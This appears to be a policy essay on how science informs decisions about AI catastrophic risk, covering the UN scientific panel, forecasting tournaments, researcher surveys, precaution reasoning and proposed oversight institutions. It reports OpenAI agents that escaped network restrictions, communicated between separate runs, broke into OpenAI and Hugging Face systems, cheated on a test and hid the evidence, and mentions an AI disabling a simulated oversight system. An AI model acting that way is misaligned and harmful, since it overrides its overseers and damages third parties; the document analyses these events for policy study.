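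The panel's best defence is its membership. The UN called the report the first global, independent assessment of AI (UN News, *‘The science is here’*, 2026). That is slightly overstated, since the earlier report also had advisers from many countries, but the UN panel's members come from a much wider range. Members from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel put their names to a broad consensus that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI. Negotiators can use that agreement even if the science behind it is not new. The panel also called this report preliminary and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027, so it has time to add a confidence scale and record its dissents.

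### A brief on the Hugging Face break-in

Thematic briefs are meant to let the panel respond to events between its yearly reports, and the first real test of this came within weeks. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. The disclosure dates in the table come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

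| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility | 5 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 41 |
| 21 September | The panel publishes its brief | 67 |

The panel released an unedited advance version of the brief just over two months after the first disclosure and less than four weeks after OpenAI's technical report, in time for world leaders' annual visit to the General Assembly. The climate panel's assessments take years.

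The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could only work this fast because OpenAI and Hugging Face published what had happened. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists its sources as the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the research group METR and wider research. The agents' activity had begun in May, and OpenAI later admitted that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the panel might never have heard about them.

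The panel's main conclusion concerns misalignment, in which an AI system competently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants. It found that OpenAI's agents had jointly pursued a goal nobody had given them, which was to cheat on a test and hide the evidence. In quotations in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel distinguishes misalignment from ordinary errors, where a system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge. Making a system more capable usually reduces ordinary errors, but it makes misalignment worse because the system gets better at finding loopholes.

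The simplest explanation of the incident is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts this in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), but is more worried by another explanation, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better network security would limit the damage from such agents but would not change how they behave.

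The panel went further, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A single incident at one company, even combined with the laboratory research, is weak evidence for such a general claim. The incident does show that several safeguards can fail together, including network isolation, monitoring, and the handling of passwords and other credentials. This is serious because safety engineers usually add layers of protection on the assumption that they will not all fail at once.

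The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It also refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control, and pointed out that stopping these agents does not prove that anyone could stop more capable ones.

The panel's definition of loss of control may cause trouble, though. It covers any case in which people cannot reliably control an autonomous AI system, while Bengio and colleagues count only cases in which control is extremely costly or impossible to regain. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for weeks but eventually stopped them, so the incident might count under the panel's definition but does not count under Bengio and colleagues' definition. The same scientist led both reports in the same year, and ministers should not have to work out which definition applies.

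The panel made no formal recommendations. It described methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for decision-makers. News coverage dropped much of this caution. Global Issues, for example, presented the options as a demand in its headline, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). This was partly understandable, because the panel's own press release quotes one member, the software engineer Qinghua Lu, saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

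### From Geneva to Bridgetown

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the panel published its *Preliminary Report*. More than 30 panel members planned to attend. A small foreign ministry would have had very little time to read the long technical report, let alone decide what to do about it. The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, which does not bind governments.

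The Dialogue's clearest achievement was its attendance. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI before, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. The panel therefore had a much larger audience than the earlier summits did, but many delegates needed an introduction to the subject more than the latest findings.

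The brief got more attention in New York. On the day it appeared, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", as dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports. They also wanted governments to explore an international institution that could set standards and make verification possible. Guterres welcomed both texts and encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel. The declaration's wording is close to the panel's concerns, but the brief is unlikely to have caused it, because diplomats do not usually draft and agree such a text in one day. The brief may have helped to publicise the declaration.

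On 23 November Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The panel held its second meeting alongside the summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). The organisers planned no negotiated text. Instead, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight to manage AI risk "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

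The framework would include shared approaches to testing, basic rules on transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot do this alone. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Countries would use it to build their own safety institutions.

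Mottley wanted something firmer. She thought an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to switch off a model it had bought. A small country on its own has little chance of getting such terms from a large company, so it has good reason to seek common rules.

According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, the hosts' closing statement was a political appeal without fixed funding. Guterres hoped for about $3 billion to start a fund for AI capacity in poorer countries, but the statement named no donors. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The United States had not boycotted the discussion altogether, since it had planned to send a senior diplomat.

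France was pursuing a parallel effort. In a video message to the summit, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris call for AI security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wanted to require companies to accept its principles before selling in the signatories' markets. This requirement would put more pressure on companies than anything Guterres proposed, and it would not need a UN vote.

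### Has the panel influenced any decision?

Most people who cite the panel already agree with it. Guterres proposed its members and has called for international action on AI for years, so his praise is poor evidence that the findings persuaded anyone. His proposals at Bridgetown resemble the methods the panel described in September, particularly incident reporting and independent evaluation, but AI scientists had been asking for both since at least 2024. Gill, whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, also helped to organise the summit, so the ideas could have reached Guterres without the panel's reports.

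Gill gives more credit to events. He told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the summit grew out of concern about AI systems hacking into websites and acting against their instructions. He also said that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, up from close to 50 a year earlier. The brief came out the day before those speeches began, too late to have prompted many of the mentions.

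The panel may have had more effect on the testing of AI in local languages. It had reported in July that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text, and that safeguards designed elsewhere may miss local dangers, such as a fraudster in East Africa using AI to imitate a mobile-money service in a local language. For the Bridgetown summit, the panel prepared a paper on testing in national languages, and one of its members, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, said that models did much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Guterres included local testing among the summit's aims in his opening speech, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Rich countries' testing institutes had given this less attention, so the panel could plausibly claim some credit for putting it on the agenda,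 though no government has yet promised money for it.

There is no public sign that the United States has changed its view of the panel. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI. It contrasts Guterres's proposal with the voluntary code that American companies accepted in September. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 and has said he will recommend the subject to his successor.

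The panel's next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Governments will have a harder task there than in Geneva, because they are supposed to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact later that year. For the first time, they will have to negotiate wording on subjects that the panel has assessed. If a government that now doubts the danger of losing control of AI accepted the panel's account of that danger in New York, this would be better evidence of the panel's influence than anything it produced in 2026.

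## How much can science say about a catastrophe that has never happened?

The UN panel warned that people could lose control of AI but gave no probability, because it had no past cases to count. The scientists who forecast nuclear winter had none either. Researchers who study such dangers have to piece together other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
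|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules | That a harm is possible, and how it would come about | How large or likely it is |
| Models | Soot from burning cities cools the ground | What follows from a set of assumptions | Whether the assumptions are right |
| Laboratory tests | An AI system disables a simulated oversight system | That a system can behave this way | How often it would do so elsewhere |
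| Near misses | A false alarm of a missile attack | That a safeguard can fail | How close the failure came to disaster |
| Analogy | Volcanic eruptions as a guide to nuclear winter | What to look for | Whether the two cases differ in a way that matters |
| Expert judgement | A survey of AI researchers | What informed people believe | Whether they are right |

Bengio and colleagues report good evidence on some present harms from AI, such as those from AI-generated media, but they have to rely on theory, modelling exercises and laboratory studies for dangers from future systems. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be after release.

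A long period without disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful flights made engineers readier to neglect warnings before the tenth, which killed the crew. The same problem applies to nuclear war, which the world has avoided for the 77 years since the Soviet Union's first test. Roughly, if the risk were 1% every year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would be about 46% (0.99 to the power 77). If the yearly risk were 4%, the chance would still be about 4%. The record makes a very high yearly risk unlikely, but we can't use it to tell a risk of 1% from one in a million. It is even less informative about human extinction, because nobody would be left to observe one.

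Near misses are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A pessimist can say that the world depended on one man's judgement that night, while an optimist can say that his superiors would probably have waited for confirmation too. The Hugging Face break-in is open to the same two interpretations, since OpenAI's safeguards failed for weeks but its staff eventually stopped the agents.

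### How sure is sure enough?

Evidence never proves a scientific claim completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. In a 1953 essay, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

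Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. In 1942 Edward Teller had suggested that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it could not. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of this had been greater than about three in a million. Hans Bethe later insisted that there had never been any chance of it. But if Compton did use that limit, he could not have derived it from physics alone.

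Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. This is good advice for anyone briefing a minister, and the climate panel comes close to following it with its fixed vocabulary. The problem remains, though, because scientists still have to judge when the evidence for a probability is good enough to report it.

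Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such judgements also come much earlier in the work. One of her cases was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Between 1978 and 1990, three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Pathologists risk overstating the danger if they count every borderline growth as a tumour and understating it if they leave those growths out. AI testers face the same choice when they decide whether an odd step in an agent's log was sabotage or confusion. They can at least report whether they were trying harder to avoid overstating the danger or understating it.

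### When does a precaution pay?

The cost of error can be put into a simple formula. Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost L. If the disaster has probability p, the precaution saves p × L on average, so it is worth paying for when

p > C ÷ L

If the loss from a catastrophe would be a thousand times the cost of the precaution, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.1%. On these assumptions, a government should act even if it is 99.8% sure that nothing will happen, and it would be unreasonable to demand proof of the danger first.

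But few real precautions are this good. Most give only partial protection, and some create dangers of their own. A pause in AI development, for example, might delay a medical treatment or let a less careful developer take the lead. If the precaution removes only a share r of the risk, and adds a probability q of some other loss M, it pays when

r × p × L > C + q × M

The numbers below are invented, with L still a thousand times C and the second loss as large as the first:

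| The precaution | Disaster must be likelier than |
|---|---|
| Removes the whole risk | 0.1% |
| Removes a tenth of the risk | 1% |
| Removes a tenth, but adds a 0.5% chance of an equal disaster | 6% |

The threshold has risen sixtyfold, although nobody has learned anything new about the disaster itself. People who seem to be arguing about the probability of catastrophe may therefore be arguing about whether the proposed remedy works.

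The worst difficulty is that nobody may know p. If one respectable expert says 0.01% and another says 10%, their estimates fall on opposite sides of every threshold in the table. Averaging the two gives about 5%, which comes almost entirely from the higher estimate. The formula does not determine whether a government should use this average, prepare for the worst plausible case, or look for precautions whose benefits would exceed their costs across most of the range of estimates.

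It also gives strange advice when L is enormous. If the loss includes all the people who might ever live, the threshold is close to zero. Almost any precaution then seems worthwhile, but so does rejecting it, since someone can always imagine a small chance that the precaution itself leads to extinction.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a probability of catastrophe a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept in return for faster growth. To estimate the actual probability for comparison, it breaks the danger into four components, but its authors knew of no expert estimates for any of them.

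### Disagreement among the forecasters

The most careful attempt to get such numbers from people was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together specialists in the dangers concerned and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part over four months. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at other teams' work. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

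The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about that year, so they also scored participants on how well they predicted each other's answers. This encourages forecasters to understand the other side, but it cannot show which side is right.

The two groups ended with very different estimates. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives their medians for the period to 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The AI specialists put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at about 12% and the chance of extinction at 3 to 4%. The superforecasters put them at about 2% and 0.4%.

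By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had thought it unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, but one did in July 2025. A government therefore can't use the results to decide which group to believe about 2100, but it has some reason to think that both underestimated how fast AI would progress.

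### Why more discussion did not close the gap

For a follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to work together to find out why. The worried participants were specialists and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Both groups read each other's arguments, talked to outside experts and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

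Hardly anyone changed their estimate much. The worried group finished with a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in an article reposted by Ethical Psychology, concludes that access to information cannot explain the gap, because hearing so much new information and contrary opinion would then have shifted people more.

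The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. One of the best candidates was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected even that answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. They were much closer about the next thousand years, with the sceptics putting the chance that AI would severely harm humanity at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that extraordinary claims need strong evidence, while the worried group thought that building something cleverer than people was itself a reason to expect trouble.

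This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a warning sign will bring governments to agree, because two people with such different starting points can look at the same incident and both feel it confirms their views.

### The newest surveys

Surveys can reach many more people than a tournament can, but give them much less time to think. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest series, surveying AI researchers since 2016. It conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

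The surveyed researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The median had been 5% a year earlier. Individual answers in that earlier survey ranged from 0% to 100% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

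| Who answered | When | What they were asked about | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | about 0.4% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3 to 4% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | 10% |

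The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers' question includes outcomes in which people survive and sets no deadline. Wording can also change forecasts by decades. The researchers in the latest survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation.

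Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a discussion of AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a similar question before the event. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in one of the AI Impacts surveys because he thought its questions took a doomer's perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others who shared his view also declined, the published numbers are too high, but nobody knows how many did.

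The 10% figure became famous in September 2026, partly because Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that this was not an unreasonable estimate, although "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Hubinger's claim is much stronger than the survey's, since it covers only extinction and only ten years. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models, and their answers also came to about 10%. This agreement adds little evidence, because language models learn from what people have written.

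These numbers are useful mainly because they show ministers that more than a few eccentrics take the danger seriously. But a treaty negotiator should not treat a median of 10% as a measurement of the risk, because it only summarizes the opinions of the people who replied to an emailed survey.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues warn about both sides of the evidence dilemma, acting too early and waiting too long. They add that early measures may become entrenched even if they do not work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stresses the danger of waiting, because the evidence may arrive too late for policymakers to use.

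Evidence about AI can age quickly. The AI Impacts survey took 21 months to go from questions to publication. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the systems would have been able to complete tasks roughly 8 to 38 times as long by the end of those 21 months.

The dilemma is less severe if the harm would arrive gradually and people could undo it. Governments could wait for better evidence about AI's effect on jobs, because unemployment would show up in the statistics and they could respond. If they waited for evidence of an irreversible loss of control over AI, they would be too late to respond. Early action also varies in how easily it can be undone. An information requirement is easy to repeal if it proves useless, but the effects of a ban are hard to reverse once it has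 driven companies and researchers abroad.

### Should rules wait for evidence of harm?

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. He said regulation had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him in an open letter that there was little scientific evidence of such harm from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado later argued that regulators should keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems.

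The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more fundamentally in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI is not meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate the predictions. In an essay the same year, they added that forecasters of AI catastrophe also lack a well-tested theory like the physics astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. They think governments should not impose costly restrictions based on such estimates, though they favour measures that would be useful whatever the true probability.

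The tournament's results support them on the numbers. When thoughtful people who have heard the same arguments still give estimates as far apart as 20% and 0.12%, neither figure is a safe basis for policy. But a government that refuses to use a probability still has to decide whether to act. If it does nothing, it is acting as though the risk is too low to justify a precaution. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even subjective estimates are worth using to set priorities, especially when some of the people giving high ones helped develop the technology.

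Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can stop the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed it but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so there may be few papers about an insidious harm simply because it is hard to test for.

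They add that industries facing regulation have often asked for more research to delay it. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare his words with very similar ones about AI. The comparison is a fair warning about motives but a weaker argument about risk, because by 1965 epidemiologists had already linked smoking to a great many deaths, while nobody has died in an AI catastrophe.

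Their most useful contribution is to separate two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with their systems, in the way that a food regulator bans an ingredient. A process rule limits how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule. For a process rule they think it does the opposite, because the rule would produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, among them:

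- registering the most advanced models with the government
- having outsiders assess a system's risks and report on them
- documenting how a developer would shut its systems down
- protecting employees who report violations
- reporting serious incidents promptly

By their count, as of February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15, a government testing institute. Its incident-reporting requirement of October 2026 belongs on the same list.

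Process rules have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", because it would only mean some unnecessary paperwork for a few companies, but outside assessment can expose trade secrets, as the drug industry feared during the talks on biological weapons. Documents alone also cannot stop a dangerous system. If the first clear evidence of loss of control were an irreversible loss of control, even excellent records would not let a government act in time.

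The other side has moved towards a similar position. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues criticised their article and pointed out that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Narayanan, argued that policy should help to produce evidence as well as respond to it, for instance by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to share more information and protecting independent researchers who look for flaws.

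California followed a similar course. After his veto, Newsom asked for expert advice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended greater transparency, outside scrutiny and incident reporting. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The demand for evidence delayed legislation by a year, but the resulting law will produce more evidence. The two camps still disagree about when a government may go further and ban something.

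Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were also all in the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. They could agree on how to describe the evidence while disagreeing about what it required governments to do, roughly as Rudner would have expected.

### Who counts as an expert?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised their own field, the study of existential risk. They argued that a small and unusually uniform group had defined the field, and that many of its leading ideas came from what they called the techno-utopian approach. This approach combines a hope that technology will transform humanity with the view that the number of people who might live in the future matters enormously. On this view, a permanent halt to technological progress can itself count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp thought most people would not accept this,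 and that a few wealthy funders had too much influence over which ideas researchers could safely criticise. They wanted a wider range of scholars in the field and more public say over which risks to run.

Critics replied that Cremer and Kemp had lumped together people who disagreed with one another, and that people can object to everyone being killed without holding an unusual philosophy. A narrow group can also be right. The surveys of AI researchers offer a partial check, because most respondents work outside the field that Cremer and Kemp described and many still give high estimates. But AI researchers are also a narrow group. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers, which found that the papers stressed technical performance far more than people's rights.

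Any definition of an expert partly determines what a survey of experts will find. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 people in 37 countries, some of whom had volunteered through a public form. It defined experts by their knowledge of how to identify, assess or address harms from AI. People who think these harms are minor are less likely to spend years studying them, and so less likely to qualify as experts.

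Defining experts as people who build AI has the opposite problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried people knew the least about safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. Field thinks better explanation would help. That may be so, but worry could also lead people to read the literature, and the forecasting follow-up suggests that reading it does not convert many sceptics.

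The researchers who have seen the most advanced systems are hard to survey. Employees of the leading companies were probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey, because their employers publish less than they used to. In September 2026 the campaign group Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about half. The organisers found the interviewees through their own contacts and admitted that the sample was not representative. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI company pays her.

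*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another recent survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. Their technical knowledge gives them some authority on how these systems might fail, but much less on whether the possible benefits justify the risk.

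## Which institutions would give science a larger part in decisions on AI and other catastrophic risks?

Scientists need access to a dangerous AI model to assess it, and their findings matter only if somebody has to respond. Proposals for new institutions differ mainly in how much access they give scientists and whether they require a response. Some would create a panel that only writes reports. Others would give inspectors legal powers, or oblige governments to act once a test gives a certain result. Most of the proposals date from 2023 or later, and AI executives helped write several of them.

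### A panel that governments cannot edit

On 19 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) called for a scientific panel on AI like the one on climate. Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a design in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. They named the climate panel as their inspiration but left out its best-known feature, government approval of its summaries. Their panel would assess what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what dangers follow. It would also estimate when AI might reach particular milestones and develop standard tests where none existed, but it would have no power to regulate.

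The panel would depend on companies to share information about their systems voluntarily. Mustafa Suleyman and colleagues hoped that developers would share it in detail if the panel protected their trade secrets. The proposal does not specify who would choose the scientists. Three of its seven authors came from the industry: Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, Dario Amodei ran Anthropic and Eric Schmidt had run Google. They knew what a useful panel would need to see, but they also stood to benefit from one with no power over their companies.

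There are now two independent panels on AI, the one that writes the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's, but neither can require a company to show it anything.

### A panel whose summaries governments approve

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin School brought experts together to discuss what the UN should do. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single panel could do the whole job, because its aims would conflict. Peer review makes a report more rigorous but excludes companies' newest data. A wide membership brings political support but slows the work. Government approval gives findings authority but tempts delegates to soften them, especially estimates of how likely a future danger is.

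They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would publish one every few years on both benefits and risks, and governments would take part in drafting it, as they do at the climate panel. Independent academics hosted by an organisation outside the UN would write the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI.

Pouget and colleagues also considered the UN's committee on atomic radiation, where governments supply data and comment on drafts but approve nothing. They thought this model would suit AI less well because radiation science changes slowly, and the committee has only 31 member countries and avoids economic questions.

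Governments did nearly the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues advised. The UN created a panel that reports every year and submits nothing for approval, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain that Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls arduous. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led panel inside the UN might say too little about risk and still fail to win governments' commitment. The panel has written a great deal about risk, but the warning about governments' commitment looks right so far.

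The independent report still needs a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues found three candidates, none of them ideal. The network of testing institutes has the technical knowledge but few members. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has long produced yearly expert reports, but China would be unlikely to join as an equal. The International Science Council, which represents scientific bodies around the world, is more independent of governments but often has to raise money project by project.

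### Joint testing by national institutes

Testing institutes, which governments proposed and set up, can run a model themselves instead of relying on what its developer publishes. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to develop tests together, and that August OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to new models before and after release. These agreements are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the British and American institutes also warned in a joint 2024 report of AI agents that could help build other systems "specialized to cause harm".

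Each government hires its own scientists, so one institute can repeat another's tests. This could be very useful between rivals, because a government is more likely to believe a result that its own staff have reproduced. But the existing network does not include China, and British testers lost access in September 2026, which showed that even an ally can shut testers out.

Some governments want to go further. In September 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would assess AI models, according to Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026).

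### Inspectors on the atomic energy model

An inspector, unlike an invited tester, has a right to enter. *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (PRWeb, 2023) reports on an open letter of October 2023 that asked for a treaty limiting the computing power anyone could use to train a model. A commission like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check compliance. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Yi Zeng, a leading Chinese researcher on AI safety.

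Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, were more cautious. They worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, and proposed an organisation that would set safety standards, help countries to meet them and perhaps monitor compliance. They described several degrees of monitoring:

- Governments report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement.
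- The organisation checks whether each country's regulator is doing its job, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety.
- Inspectors look for large data centres and visit them.

They also cited the international authority proposed in 1946, but as a precedent for a separate partnership that would develop or hold advanced AI itself.

Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of looking for a physical material. The IAEA assumes that a country needs about eight kilograms of plutonium to make a bomb, and its inspectors can weigh what a plant holds. Nobody can weigh a trained AI model, and a thief can copy one without removing the original. AI inspectors would have to monitor training, which takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity for the largest models.

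That would work for only a limited time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold every two years. If a dangerous model costs $100 million to train today, an equally dangerous one would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. By then far more data centres could train such a model, and inspectors would struggle to watch them all.

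Governments may also fear that inspectors will learn their secrets. Ho and colleagues think automated monitoring might check a large training run without revealing what is in it. When they wrote, nobody had shown that this would satisfy a suspicious government.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

Governments can ignore a report from a panel or an inspector. A threshold agreed in advance would give them less freedom to do so, because they would already have promised to act on a particular finding.

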